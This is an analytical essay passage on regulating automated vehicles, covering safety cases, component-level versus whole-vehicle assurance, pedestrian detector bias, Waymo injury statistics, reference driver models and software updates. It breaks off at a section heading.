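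The safety case brings this material together. It has to show that the ADS is free from unreasonable risk and that it is at least as safe as a "competent and careful" human driver. The authority can then check whether the claims are true. In its comments on the draft, Consumer Reports (2026), the American consumer organisation, described the mechanisms as a review of the safety management documents, an evaluation of the safety case and possible confirmatory testing. In a confirmatory test, the authority tests claims the manufacturer has already made. The trailer would be a good subject for one, but someone at the authority would have to think of it.

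After approval, the vehicle must record safety-relevant data that investigators and authorities can retrieve. The manufacturer must quickly notify the authority of critical occurrences, follow up with short-term reports on serious events, and report periodically on wider trends. The claim about cyclists' injuries in the fragment above depends on these reports.

A safety case of this kind could include a claim about how the remaining risk is shared, with its own evidence and objections. If the two required conclusions were read as covering only how much risk there is and how well the car drives, the claim would be included only if the authority asked for it or the manufacturer volunteered it.

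### Which careful driver, and which road users

Much depends on how a manufacturer defines a competent and careful driver. Proposed wording in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* treats the phrase as a general concept for comparison that doesn't depend on the technology. The manufacturer would explain how it derived and applied its definition, taking national differences into account. It could compare the ADS with a reference driver, compare the vehicle's behaviour with what such a driver would do, as Britain's draft principles do, or combine the two. The wording doesn't presume that any one approach is better, and it calls for care in selecting and interpreting data on human drivers.

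This flexibility is an ethical problem because a manufacturer could choose whichever method made its car look better. In the manufacturer's model, a reference driver who reacts in under a second may never have to slow down for a row of parked vans, while a list of good driving habits would probably include slowing down. Consumer Reports raised a related objection to the draft's human benchmark. It accepts a hypothetical driver as a starting point, but thinks the comparison is insufficient without objective criteria that a manufacturer can certify against and a regulator can check. The guidance is not final. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026), a working party sent it to the vehicle forum for discussion in November 2026, with possible adoption in March 2027.

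A dispute about animals shows how much a definition can matter. In May 2026 an expert from Sentient Futures, an organisation concerned with animals and other sentient beings, proposed including them in the regulations' definition of "other road user". The other experts replied that the draft already recognised animals as relevant to driving, since one of its tables lists animal behaviour in as much detail as the behaviour of pedestrians and cyclists. Some also asked whether an ADS would then have to respond to insects. The experts agreed to explore the proposal further in Brussels in July.

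The reply about the table is reasonable for avoiding collisions, because a car that must anticipate a dog running into the road will brake for it. But a car can anticipate an animal without its developer owing the animal anything. In the robotaxi fragment, the top claim covers every group of road users. If dogs, deer and horses are road users, the developer must argue that the service doesn't put undue risk on them either, and must gather evidence on how many it hits. If they are only hazards, the developer can treat hitting a deer mainly as a danger to the people in the car. A definition could easily exclude insects by covering only animals above a certain size, but somebody would have to choose that size and defend it.

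### Arguing towards the answer you want

The best-known critic of safety cases is Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011), she argued that they invite confirmation bias. A team that sets out to argue that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is, give that evidence too much weight, and explain away any evidence that it isn't. She wanted engineers to try to show that the system is unsafe instead, because people who look for hazards find more of them.

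The standard example is the Nimrod, a British military aircraft that had a safety case but caught fire and crashed in Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the people who prepared the safety case had assumed that an aircraft with decades of service must be safe, and had treated the document largely as paperwork. It also concluded that a competent safety case would have caught the danger of fire, so defenders of the method can fairly blame the execution. But the method is also partly to blame, because it makes careless work look thorough.

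Confirmation bias is probably worse in ethics than in safety. A wrong claim about brakes will eventually be contradicted by a crash. If a developer wrongly claims that its cars are considerate towards cyclists, the contrary evidence may be that some people stopped cycling, which no crash report will record. Both ethics templates also start from the conclusion the developer wants. Porter and colleagues say that others can use their pattern to challenge a claim as well as to justify it, and they warn against using it as a checklist. A hostile reader can attack an explicit argument more easily than a pile of test reports, but this helps only if there is such a reader with time to read the argument.

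In 2020 Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby proposed Assurance 2.0, a stricter form of assurance case that tries to make hostile scrutiny part of the process. Whoever writes the case must search for defeaters (reasons the argument might be wrong), record each one, and show either why it fails or why the remaining doubt is tolerable. The goal is a case so complete that no credible new information would change the decision. Each claim should also follow from what supports it, so that any gap in the reasoning is visible.

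They also ask how well a piece of evidence discriminates between a claim and its denial. One simple measure is a ratio:

strength = P(evidence if the claim is true) / P(evidence if the claim is false)

Suppose a developer claims that its robotaxi leaves a true 1.5 metres around bicycle trailers, and reports 200 faultless passes around ordinary bicycles. That result is equally likely whether the claim is true or false, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the passes add no support. Suppose the developer instead reports 20 faultless passes around trailers, a result with a probability of 90% if the claim is true and 5% if it is false. The ratio is then 18, which is strong support from a tenth as many passes. These percentages are invented, and in a real case somebody would have to justify them. A developer prone to confirmation bias would be tempted to give the 200 passes more prominence.

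The example also illustrates a warning from Ibrahim Habli, one of Porter's co-authors, who said at the York workshop that numbers crowd out qualitative argument. Once a document contains the figure 200, readers discuss whether 200 is enough, and nobody asks whether ordinary bicycles were the right thing to test. Ethical claims are especially vulnerable because the 1.5-metre gap and the injury rate are easy to check, while whether the developer properly answered the cyclists' objections can't be measured. Bloomfield and Rushby's later work partly addresses this problem by having assessors judge whether the reasoning is sound before they attach any probabilities to it. Habli's warning still applies to an assessor in a hurry, who will look for the numbers first.

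Even with these refinements, the company still writes the case. It knows that each flaw it finds in its own argument may delay a launch, so the most useful defeaters will tend to come from outside, from an authority, a rival's engineers or a cycling charity. Consumer Reports similarly warned that under American self-certification, a safety case without independent assessment could become an unreviewed self-attestation. It suggested that NHTSA either evaluate the claims itself or require outside experts to do so. NHTSA has at least kept the safety case under consideration. It submitted a paper to the UN working group on ADS in October 2026, listed on GlobalAutoRegs (2026), that includes the safety case among the possible chapters.

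## Whether ethical properties of the parts carry over to the whole vehicle

The sample argument for a robotaxi service used some evidence about the detector and the planner, and some from measurements of the whole car. If evidence about the parts were enough, an authority's job would be much easier, because it could approve a pedestrian detector once, as it approves a headlamp, and accept it in every car that used it. This works only if a vehicle meets an ethical requirement whenever each of its parts does. Safety engineers have argued over the equivalent claim about safety for decades, and much of what they found applies to ethics.

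### Accidents in which every part works

Nancy Leveson, the critic of safety cases, rejects the claim that safety carries over from the parts to the whole in her book *Engineering a Safer World* (2011). One of her examples is NASA's Mars Polar Lander, which was lost in 1999. During the descent, its landing legs unfolded and produced a brief false signal, which was normal for those legs. The software treated the signal as touchdown, as its specification required, and shut down the engines too early. The legs and the software both met their requirements, but the designers had overlooked how they would interact.

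Leveson calls this a component interaction accident and concludes that "safety is a system property, not a component property". A car's brakes, for example, can work perfectly and still not prevent a collision because the driver applied them too late. Conversely, a system with unreliable parts can be safe if its designers made sure that it fails harmlessly.

In *Safety-III*, a paper about healthcare, Leveson (2026) explains this by context. A gun is equally reliable in an empty desert and a crowded shopping centre, but firing it is safe only in the desert. Similarly, the slower pedestrian detector discussed earlier is acceptable only in a car that creeps past parked vans. *Safety assurance of complex systems Part 1*, from the certification company DNV, likewise says that components do not possess the property "safety" at all, because it arises from their interactions.

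A fair distribution of risk depends on context even more than safety does, because it is a comparison between groups of people on the road, and no part of a car contains that comparison. But this doesn't mean an assessor can ignore the parts. Leveson still considers the study of components necessary and presents the study of whole systems as an addition to it. She refutes the claim that good parts are enough, but leaves open how much an assessor can learn from them.

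### When guarantees about parts add up

John Rushby, who later co-developed Assurance 2.0, looked for conditions under which results about parts do carry over to the whole. In *Modular Certification* (2001), he asked whether an authority could certify a piece of aircraft software once and reuse the result in other aircraft. Manufacturers wanted this because certification is expensive and because they were moving functions from dedicated computers onto shared ones.

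Rushby concludes that modular certification is infeasible in its most general form, because a part that fails can affect others to which it has no normal connection. He gives the example of an aircraft tyre. An engineer who specifies one considers its strength, its grip on a wet runway, and the weight and take-off speed of the aircraft, but not the fuel tanks, because the tyres have nothing to do with them in normal operation. In 2000 a tyre burst on a Concorde taking off from Paris, debris from it ruptured a fuel tank, and 113 people died. The same tyre might have posed no such hazard on an aircraft with a different layout.

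A narrower version can work for software. Computer scientists call it assume-guarantee reasoning. Each part has a guarantee that holds if certain assumptions are true, and another part's guarantee supplies those assumptions. For a car that meets somebody standing in its lane, the argument might go like this:

1. If the light and weather are within stated limits and nothing blocks the view, the detector reports every person in the lane at least 38 metres ahead.
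2. If the detector reports every such person at least 38 metres ahead, and the car is doing no more than 40 mph on a dry road, the planner and brakes stop the car in time.
3. So, within those limits of light, weather, view, road surface and speed, the car stops for every person standing in its lane.

One assessor can check the first step without the car, and another can check the second without the detector. If the developer later installs a different detector with the same guarantee, nobody has to repeat the second step. The proofs about decision-making agents described earlier take the same form as the second step, with the agent's beliefs as the assumption.

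Real parts often depend on each other. The detector's images may blur at high speed, so its guarantee depends on the planner limiting the speed, while the planner's guarantee depends on the detector working. Rushby warns that such circular reasoning can be unsound. If two drivers meet at a narrow bridge and each promises to go after the other has gone, both can keep their promises even if neither ever moves. Rushby cites a rule by the computer scientist Kenneth McMillan that avoids this problem. Roughly, each part must keep its guarantee at a given moment as long as the other has kept its own at every earlier moment, so the argument can start at the first moment and work forwards.

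Certification also has to deal with failure, so Rushby gives each part fallback guarantees. If dirt covers the camera, for example, the detector might guarantee only to report that its view is obscured, and the planner might guarantee to slow down in response. The engineer must show that a fault in one part never causes a worse fault in another, which could set off a "domino effect". The parts must also be unable to interfere with each other except through their stated connections, a condition called partitioning. Without partitioning, a detector that shares a computer with the planner might use so much of the computer's capacity at a crowded crossing that the planner reacts late.

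Even in aviation, regulators have been reluctant to certify a whole system on the basis of its parts. Rushby wrote in a later set of slides, *Compositional Certification*, that he knew of no stringent certification regime that endorsed this approach. The American aviation regulator certified only aeroplanes, engines and propellers, with some weaker provisions for reusable software. Regulators dealt with interactions by examining the whole system and the inside of every component.

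### What the open road does to the guarantees

The argument from the car's parts to the whole car has a gap that is hard to close. The detector supplies what the planner needs, but no part or supplier can guarantee that a street will contain only the kinds of people, clothing and light on which the developer tested the detector. A company can limit the car's operational design domain to certain weather and speeds, but it can't exclude unusual pedestrians, such as a man carrying a mattress.

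The word "every" in the first step is also a problem, because a trained network detects only some percentage of people, and percentages are harder to combine than strict guarantees. If a camera and a lidar each miss 1% of pedestrians independently, both miss the same person once in 10,000 cases. If the same people are hard for both to detect, the figure could be as high as one in 100.

Tests on a small vehicle show how such assumptions fail in practice. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS*, ran a self-driving golf cart on rollers, facing a panel printed with the back of a car. The cart's object detector often classified the panel as a "bed", most likely because of the white space around the picture. The cart also had a safety monitor that used lidar to find obstacles in the camera's blind spot. The blind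 spot was acceptable only if the lidar covered it, but nobody had a sound guarantee that it did. In one case, the lidar either failed to detect an obstacle there or measured its distance badly.

The cart also sometimes judged an object at a safe distance to be too close, and a single such error made it brake to a complete stop before it could speed up again. The team proposed braking only after several braking signals in a row, which would prevent needless stops but delay the response to a real pedestrian. The low detection rate, the blind spot and the needless stops had not appeared in a fully virtual simulation, and the team attributed them to differences between the real environment and behaviour and those it had assumed. The cart was an early prototype in a cramped room, so its error rates cannot be applied to a commercial robotaxi, but a robotaxi's developer has to make the same kinds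 of assumption.

Bloomfield and colleagues recommend starting with requirements for the whole transport service and then assigning them to parts. They also advise against assuming that failures are independent, and suspect that some vision software may be impossible to verify against the properties that matter for a vehicle's safety. Guidance from the Safety Critical Systems Club (2022), a professional network, has separate objectives for each computation, for the architecture connecting them, and for the complete vehicle. One of the architecture objectives is to tolerate inputs inconsistent with the training inputs, which requires engineers to plan for the detector to perform inadequately at times.

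Some ethical requirements are easier than others to verify by inspecting the parts. If the perception software passes the planner only positions, sizes and speeds, an assessor can show from that interface that the planner never receives a label for age or sex. This is good evidence that the vehicle complies with a ban on using such information, and it holds on any street. It isn't conclusive, because size and walking speed are still clues to age. A requirement about how much risk each group bears is much harder to verify this way, because that risk also depends on who is on the street and how they move.

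### Fair parts, unfair whole

Computer scientists have proved a related result about fairness. Dwork and Ilvento (2018), in *Fairness Under Composition*, use a definition under which a system is fair if it gives similar people similar chances of each outcome. If p is one person's chance and q another's, then

|p − q| ≤ D

where D measures how much the two people differ in ways that matter for the task. Two equally qualified applicants have D = 0 for a job advertisement, so a fair advertiser must give them the same chance of seeing it.

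Suppose a website has one advertising slot, and a grocery company outbids an employer whenever both want it. The employer bids 80% of the time for each of two equally qualified applicants. The grocery company bids 50% of the time for the first applicant and 10% for the second, which is fair because the first buys far more groceries online. The first applicant sees the job advertisement with probability (1 − 0.5) × 0.8 = 40%, and the second with probability (1 − 0.1) × 0.8 = 72%. The website therefore treats the two applicants very differently even though both advertisers bid fairly.

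Another of their examples applies to cars almost directly. Two groups have the same average chance of success at a single attempt. Everybody in the first group has a 75% chance, while half of the second group have a 50% chance and the other half are certain to succeed. If an attempt is one camera image and success is detection, a detector tested on single images misses 25% of each group and looks fair. But a car takes many images, and after two independent ones the detector has still not detected 6.25% of the first group and 12.5% of the second. The second group might be wheelchair users, half of whom use a model that was rare in the training images.

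A designer can also combine parts that look unfair into a fair system. Dwork and Ilvento conclude that testing the parts without understanding the whole system can't show whether the system is fair or unfair. Their theorems show that fair parts can form an unfair system, but not that they always do, so an assessor has to examine how a particular car's parts fit together before judging it either way.

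### Which pedestrians detectors miss

Of a vehicle's parts, researchers have measured the fairness of pedestrian detectors most directly. *Bias Behind the Wheel* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2023, revised 2024) tested eight detectors on 8,311 street images from four datasets. Two people independently labelled each pedestrian as male or female and as an adult or a child, and one American dataset already had skin-tone labels. On average, the detectors missed 43.9% of the 591 children and 23.8% of the 19,524 adults, and all eight missed a significantly higher proportion of children than of adults. At night, they missed 63.2% of children and 37.7% of adults.

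The skin tone results show how unstable such findings can be. King's College London's *Driverless cars worse at detecting children and darker skinned pedestrians say scientists*, a press release about the first version of the study, reported that detection was just over 7.5% more accurate for light-skinned pedestrians. In the revised version, the detectors missed 30.2% of light-skinned and 29.7% of dark-skinned pedestrians, a negligible difference in the opposite direction. Some earlier studies of older detectors found worse results for darker skin. *Fairness in Autonomous Driving* (2024) suggests that newer models, which process the whole image at once, may use the whole person instead of a few pixels of exposed skin. At present, the evidence of a disadvantage is much stronger for children than for people with darker skin.

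A more recent study, *Beyond Overall Accuracy* (Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues, 2025), used far more pedestrians but looked at posture instead of age or skin tone. It tested eight detectors, including versions of the recent YOLOv12, on 194,909 pedestrians from 31 European cities. The detectors were biased against people with their legs together, people with straight elbows and people seen from the side. The bias against people seen from the side is worrying because people crossing in front of a car are usually side-on to it. Hiding the lower body also reduced detection more than hiding the head did, which matters because a parked car hides the legs first.

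These numbers are hard to turn into a requirement, because a limit on the gap between children and adults can favour a detector that misses more children. The detector CSP had the smallest gap in the work by Li and colleagues, at 12.7 percentage points, while Faster R-CNN had a gap of 20.8. But CSP missed 50% of children and Faster R-CNN only 26%. A rule that limited the gap to 15 points would accept CSP and reject Faster R-CNN.

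The miss rate also depends on how the rest of the car uses the detector. Khoshkdahan and colleagues found that the detector ALFNet missed 7% of pedestrians when they counted all its detections, and 61% when they counted only those with a confidence of at least 75%. Whoever connects the detector to the planner has to choose that threshold, which trades missed people against needless braking. Both studies tested detectors on individual camera images, whereas a robotaxi usually has other sensors and captures the same person many times a second, so the results, though good evidence about the detectors, are weak evidence about any particular car.

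### The same detector at two speeds

Li and colleagues think the age gap may arise because children take up less of the image, which gives a detector less information. If so, detectors do find children, but later than they find adults. A person's height in an image is roughly proportional to their real height divided by their distance, so a detector that detects a 1.75-metre adult at 45 metres would detect a 1.48-metre child at about 38 metres.

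Take a car with this detector and the same response time (0.5 seconds) and braking (7 metres per second every second) as the car that passed the parked vans. An adult or a child is standing in its lane in plain view. At speed v, in metres per second, the car needs this distance to stop:

stopping distance = 0.5v + v² / (2 × 7)

If it first detects the person at distance d and can't stop in time, it hits them at this speed:

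impact speed = √(v² − 2 × 7 × (d − 0.5v))

| Speed | Stopping distance | Adult, detected at 45 m | Child, detected at 38 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 mph | 19.6 m | Stops | Stops |
| 40 mph | 31.8 m | Stops | Stops |
| 46 mph | 40.5 m | Stops | Hits at 5.9 m/s |
| 50 mph | 46.9 m | Hits at 5.1 m/s | Hits at 11.1 m/s |

At 30 mph the car stops for both the adult and the child with at least 18 metres to spare, so the difference in detection harms neither. At 46 mph the car misses the adult and hits the child. At 50 mph it hits both, but it hits the child with nearly five times as much energy for its weight. The detector is the same throughout, so a report on its fairness would contain the same figures for all four rows.

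The difference in range would also matter little if somebody stepped out from between vans 18 metres ahead, because 18 metres is well within both ranges. The important factor would then be how quickly the detector found a person who had just appeared, and it might or might not take longer to find a child than an adult.

### Equal detection and unequal risk

A car can also treat people unfairly even if its detector works equally well for all of them. Suppose it detects cyclists and motorcyclists equally early and often. The engineers wanted to reduce delays, and the car spends more time stuck behind bicycles, so they set the planner to leave cyclists only 1 metre when overtaking but motorcyclists 1.5 metres. If both kinds of rider swerve by more than 1 metre once in 10,000 passes and by more than 1.5 metres once in 100,000, cyclists face ten times the risk of contact on each pass. No test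 of the detector would reveal this difference, but injury figures for each group would once the fleet had driven far enough.

Giving cyclists and motorcyclists the same gap might not make their risk equal. Cyclists probably wobble more, especially uphill or in a gusty wind, so they would still be at greater risk even if the detector and the planner treated both groups identically.

The planner can also acquire a bias that nobody intended. Earlier research found that human drivers yield differently depending on a pedestrian's race and gender. *LLM-Driven Autonomous Vehicles Can Inherit Human Driver Biases in Pedestrian Yielding* (2026) introduces a benchmark to test whether general-purpose AI models do the same when they make driving decisions, and reports that they can. This bias arises in the decision to yield, so improving the detector would not remove it. The planner in a commercial robotaxi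 may behave differently from these models, but the results still give an authority a reason to test yielding directly in any vehicle that learned from human behaviour.

### What evidence about a part can establish

Examining a part is a good way to find defects. If a camera-based detector misses most wheelchair users, an assessor can find out in an afternoon with a few thousand images, whereas a car on the road might take months to meet enough wheelchair users for anyone to notice. The result doesn't prove that the car endangers them, since a lidar might detect the people the camera misses. But it gives the authority good reason to withhold approval until the developer shows that something else in the car makes up for the fault.

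A part can also limit what the whole car can do. If nothing else in the car can recognise a person, the planner can't brake for a child until the detector has detected the child. If that happens at 38 metres, a car with the brakes in the example can't stop in time from above about 44 mph, however well the planner works. The authority can rely on this limit without a road test, but the limit doesn't guarantee that the car will stop in time from every lower speed, because that also depends on the planner triggering the brakes and the brakes working.

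The limit can then become a condition of use. An authority might approve the car for roads where it never exceeds 40 mph, which makes the difference in the detector harmless as long as the other assumptions hold. On a wet road where the brakes can slow the car by only 4 metres per second each second, the highest safe speed falls to just under 35 mph, so the condition has to cover the weather too. Someone also has to test the car's output to check that it meets the condition.

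The condition protects only the people whose detection distance somebody measured. By the same calculation, the car would detect a five-year-old who is 1.1 metres tall at about 28 metres. It could stop in time on a dry road only at 37 mph or less, and at the approved 40 mph it would hit the child at about 7 metres per second.

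## Whether enough behaviour can be observed

Good parts don't guarantee considerate driving, so an authority also has to watch the whole vehicle. How long it has to watch depends on how rare the behaviour is. A robotaxi may overtake cyclists every day but drive for years without injuring one.

### How many miles without a death

Suppose a fleet has driven n miles without killing anybody. Its true death rate may still be above zero, because it may have been lucky. If deaths occur independently at a constant rate of r per mile, the chance of a clean record is (1 − r)ⁿ, which for small r is almost exactly e^(−rn). To be 95% confident, a statistician finds the rate at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

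e^(−rn) = 0.05, so rn = −ln 0.05 ≈ 3, and r ≈ 3/n

Any higher rate would make the clean record less likely still, so 3/n is the 95% upper bound on the fleet's death rate.

Human drivers in the United States have recently killed about 1.2 people per 100 million miles. To show that it is no worse, an autonomous fleet would need to drive 3 ÷ (1.2 per 100 million), or 250 million, miles without a death. Showing that it is no worse for a particular group takes many more miles. If the group accounts for a sixth of deaths, as pedestrians roughly do in the United States, the human rate is 0.2 per 100 million miles, and the fleet would need to drive 1.5 billion miles without killing anyone in the group. If the fleet causes one death overall, the 3 in the first calculation becomes about 4.7, and the 250 million miles become about 395 million.

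In 2016 Kalra and Paddock made this calculation famous in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. Using the 2013 rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, they found that a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death, which would take 100 cars 12.5 years of driving day and night at 25 mph. If there were some deaths, showing that the fleet was 20% safer than human drivers, with an 80% chance of detecting the difference, would take those cars 11 billion miles and about 500 years. They concluded that developers could not prove safety by test-driving before release. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) objected that such estimates in the billions relied on the normal distribution, which is inaccurate for small numbers of crashes. The objection doesn't affect the 275 million figure, which doesn't rely on that approximation.

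Kalra and Paddock's arithmetic still holds, but their assumption about fleet size is out of date. When they wrote, Google's 55 test cars had driven about 1.3 million miles autonomously. Waymo, which grew out of that project, now covers the same distance in less than three days.

### Waymo's injuries by road user

Injuries are far more common than deaths, so a large fleet can produce useful evidence about them. The British consultation paper, published in June 2026, relied on Waymo's results for 56.7 million miles to January 2025. In the same month, Waymo (2026) published an analysis of more than 220 million miles. Waymo's current figures run to the end of June 2026 and cover 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Los Angeles, the San Francisco Bay Area, Phoenix, Austin and Atlanta.

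Waymo compares the number of injury crashes its cars had with the number it would expect from average human drivers over the same distance in the same areas. It counts crashes regardless of fault. It doesn't give intervals for individual groups of road users, so those in the last column come from a standard calculation on its counts, which treats the human benchmark as exact.

| Crashes injuring | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | 95% interval for the reduction |
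|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians | 93 | 7 | 93% | 84% to 97% |
| Cyclists | 65 | 9 | 86% | 74% to 94% |
| Motorcyclists | 43 | 8 | 82% | 63% to 92% |

Waymo did this analysis itself, though it used methods its researchers had published in peer-reviewed journals. The crash counts come from reports that NHTSA requires of every ADS operator, and anyone can download the data and repeat the calculation. The human benchmark comes from police records and traffic volumes on similar roads, excluding motorways. Waymo gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most, because a dense city centre has more crashes per mile than a suburb.

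The most debatable choice is an adjustment for human crashes that nobody reports to the police. Waymo uses a national estimate that 32% of injury crashes go unreported, and it acknowledges that the share may differ between cities. Without the adjustment, the expected numbers would fall by about a third. The reductions would still be large, at roughly 89% for pedestrians, 80% for cyclists and 73% for motorcyclists.

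The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, reached a similar result when it compared about 50 million driverless Waymo miles with human driving in the same places and years. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* reports 81% fewer injury crashes per mile and 68% fewer crashes serious enough to report to the police. Police-reportable crashes were 76% lower in Phoenix and 35% lower in San Francisco, but 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small, so an authority shouldn't assume that a result from one city will hold in another.

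Some of the apparent benefit of automated vehicles comes from empty cars. Jang (2026) found in *Where ADS Crashes Differ* that about half of driverless crashes involved a vehicle with nobody inside. In the crashes compared, 28% of those involving automated vehicles injured somebody, against 66% of those involving human drivers. When the automated vehicle had people inside, 44% of crashes injured somebody. Empty vehicles therefore accounted for about 42% of the gap. This matters less for the table, because having nobody in the car does not protect a pedestrian it hits.

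Jang also shows how much the evidence depends on the companies that supply it. Few operators publish their mileage, so outsiders can't calculate a crash rate for most of them. Operators also write the official descriptions of their own crashes. Jang used a language model to classify, from these descriptions, which vehicle had struck the other. The recorded points of contact indicated that the automated vehicle had struck the other in 26 crashes, but the model classified only 7 of those that way.

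Changes in reporting rules can also affect the evidence. Since June 2025, American operators have not had to report a crash that injures nobody and causes $1,000 of damage or less, unless the automated vehicle hit another vehicle or was the only vehicle involved. Waymo (2025) stopped comparing its minor crashes with those of human drivers because no human benchmark leaves out the same crashes. The change does not affect the data on injury crashes.

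### What the injury figures leave open

Like the earlier figures, these support the claim that all three groups are safer around Waymo's cars than around average human drivers, at least in these American cities.

The figures don't show whether the three groups benefit equally. The reduction looks smaller for motorcyclists than for pedestrians, but with only eight and seven crashes the difference could easily be chance. The figures are even less informative about smaller groups. Suppose wheelchair users make up 1% of the pedestrians whom human drivers injure. Over the distance Waymo has driven in its whole history, human drivers would be expected to injure about one, so a record of none would mean almost nothing. Waymo would need to drive about 870 million miles without injuring a wheelchair user to show that it is no worse for them than human drivers.

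The benchmark also includes drivers who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones, whom Britain's draft principles would leave out of the comparison. Waymo says it can't calculate a crash rate for sober, attentive drivers alone, because nobody knows how many miles people drive in that state. The 82% to 93% reductions would presumably be smaller against sober, attentive drivers, but nobody can say by how much.

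Injury figures also leave out conduct that injures nobody, such as passing a cyclist at 60 centimetres, and they don't show how cars make forced choices between lives. If one of the seven pedestrian crashes had involved such a choice, an investigator might learn what the car did, but couldn't infer its policy from one case. A fleet could break the German ban on distinguishing people by age or sex and still have excellent injury statistics, because situations where the breach would matter hardly ever arise.

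### Why Britain set no numerical target

Some people who responded to the British government wanted a numerical standard, such as a set percentage reduction in collisions or performance that matches the safest few per cent of human drivers. *Automated vehicles* explains why the draft principles contain neither.

The government expects to have too little data, because Britain has no large self-driving fleet and pilots will be too small and too local to yield statistically significant results in the short to medium term. By the calculation above, a pilot that drove a million miles without a death would show only that its death rate was below 3 per million miles, a limit 250 times the rate for human drivers in America.

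Choosing a benchmark would also be hard. Safety varies by type of road, official statistics may miss some collisions, and data collection problems at some police forces have made local comparisons unreliable. The government also worries about setting a standard so high that no vehicle meets it and nobody gets the benefits.

Finally, collision figures would arrive too late, because the Secretary of State has to decide whether to authorise a vehicle before it has a record on British roads.

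These are good reasons not to make a numerical target a condition of authorisation. They are weaker reasons for having no target at all, because the Act already requires a yearly review of how the vehicles perform. The government could state now what increase in cyclists' injuries, over what distance, would trigger an investigation. Choosing the figure before the results arrive would make a bad year harder to explain away.

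In a 2025 response also called *Automated vehicles*, the Royal Society for the Prevention of Accidents (RoSPA), a British safety charity, warned that overall comparisons with human drivers can hide important differences, since human performance varies with experience, impairment and conditions. RoSPA wants automated vehicles to drive at least as well as a careful and competent driver, since the technology should allow them to do better.

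### Asking what a good driver would have done

An assessor can avoid waiting for statistics by taking a single dangerous event and asking whether a good driver would have prevented the crash. The assessor simulates the event twice, once with the ADS driving and once with a reference-driver model, a computer program that stands in for the good driver. If the model avoids the collision, the ADS should too.

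*The Application of Driver Models in the Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2023) surveys the method and describes its use in UN Regulation 157, which covers automated lane keeping systems at up to 130 km/h. The regulation offers two models of a competent and careful driver as guidance.

The simpler model follows a fixed timetable when a car in the next lane cuts in. It does not respond to the other car until that car has moved 0.375 metres from the centre of its lane. It then allows 0.4 seconds for perceiving the risk and 0.75 seconds for starting to brake, and it brakes only if the time to collision is under 2 seconds. When the model brakes, a car drifting across at 0.5 metres per second will be about 0.95 metres from the centre of its lane, and a car swerving across at 1.5 metres per second will be about 2.1 metres from it. If the lanes are 3.5 metres wide and the cars 1.8 metres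 wide, the drifting car will have only just crossed the line, while the swerving car will be more than a metre over it. An attentive person would probably react faster to the swerve.

The other model predicts where both cars are heading and brakes in proportion to the danger, gently at first and harder if a crash looks imminent.

Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman (2024), in *Validation of human benchmark models for Automated Driving System approval*, tested both models on 38 real near-crashes. The events came from an American study that put cameras and radar in the cars of more than 3,000 volunteers. In each event, another car cut in and the volunteer braked in time. The researchers reconstructed the event on a computer, removed the volunteer's braking and let each model drive instead.

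The simpler model braked later than the human in 27 of the 34 events where it reacted, typically by half a second, and it crashed in three events where the human drivers had avoided a crash. The predictive model never crashed, but it braked earlier than the human in 28 of the 38 events, and once it braked for a car still two lanes away. Olleja and colleagues conclude that the simpler model is not as competent and careful as its name suggests, and that the predictive model seems overly careful.

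The comparison somewhat favours the humans, since the researchers chose events in which people had avoided a crash. This probably makes little difference, because only three of the 685 events they sampled from were crashes. Two thirds of the drivers were under 35, so they are unlikely to have been unusually good. A regulator should take the result seriously, because if the model driver reacts too late, a car can hit somebody whom an ordinary motorist would have missed, and the assessor will record the crash as unpreventable.

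Newer models may do better. The EU-funded BERTHA project has developed driver models meant to capture how varied human driving is, according to Connected Automated Driving's *Bringing Human Behaviour into Automated Driving Validation* (2026). In a simulator experiment described in *Interactive Driving Turing Test with Think-Aloud Protocol*, by Tang, Zillmann and colleagues, thirty people drove on a motorway near a vehicle controlled by either a human or a driver model. They rated the model as less realistic and less predictable than the human, but could not reliably tell which was which. However, a model could pass for a human and still drive badly, for example by imitating a typical impatient motorist.

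The two UN models also simulate only braking, and only in response to a vehicle that cuts in, moves aside to reveal a slower vehicle, or brakes ahead. Neither model could show how fast a considerate driver would have passed the parked vans.

### When the software changes

Each mile is evidence about the version of the software that drove it, and Waymo's 271.3 million miles combine many versions. The company says that splitting the data would leave too few miles for firm conclusions, and that recent miles make up most of the total. It also says it evaluates each new version separately before release. These points are reasonable, but the public figures still describe the company's record rather than the car on the road today.

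A rough calculation shows how much the pooling matters. Waymo drove about 17 million miles a month in the spring of 2026. Suppose it replaced its software every month and an authority judged each version separately. Over 17 million miles, human drivers would cause about 5.8 crashes that injure pedestrians, 4.1 that injure cyclists and 2.7 that injure motorcyclists. A month with no crashes of a given type is compatible with a true average of up to 3 a month. A month with no crashes of any of these types would therefore show that the version was safer than human drivers for pedestrians and cyclists, but it could not show this for motorcyclists. Smaller companies would learn nothing useful in a month about any of the three groups.

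Kusnirakova and Buhnova (2023), in *Rethinking Certification for Higher Trust and Ethical Safeguarding of Autonomous Systems*, reviewed 14 certification standards and found that only seven had measures for updating a certified system without repeating the whole certification. The others left unclear whether an update invalidated the certificate. They suggest replacing the valid-or-invalid certificate with a graded one whose level might fall as updates accumulate or as time passes since the last official check. They would also link the certificate to the vehicle's reputation, so that reports from other vehicles that it is behaving oddly could lower the certificate's level or suspend it.

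A sliding scale can help an authority decide which cars to retest first, but it is less useful to a pedestrian, who can't check a car's score before stepping off the kerb. The number of updates is also not very informative by itself, since twenty corrections to the map may matter less than one change to the overtaking gap.

### Passing the test without driving well

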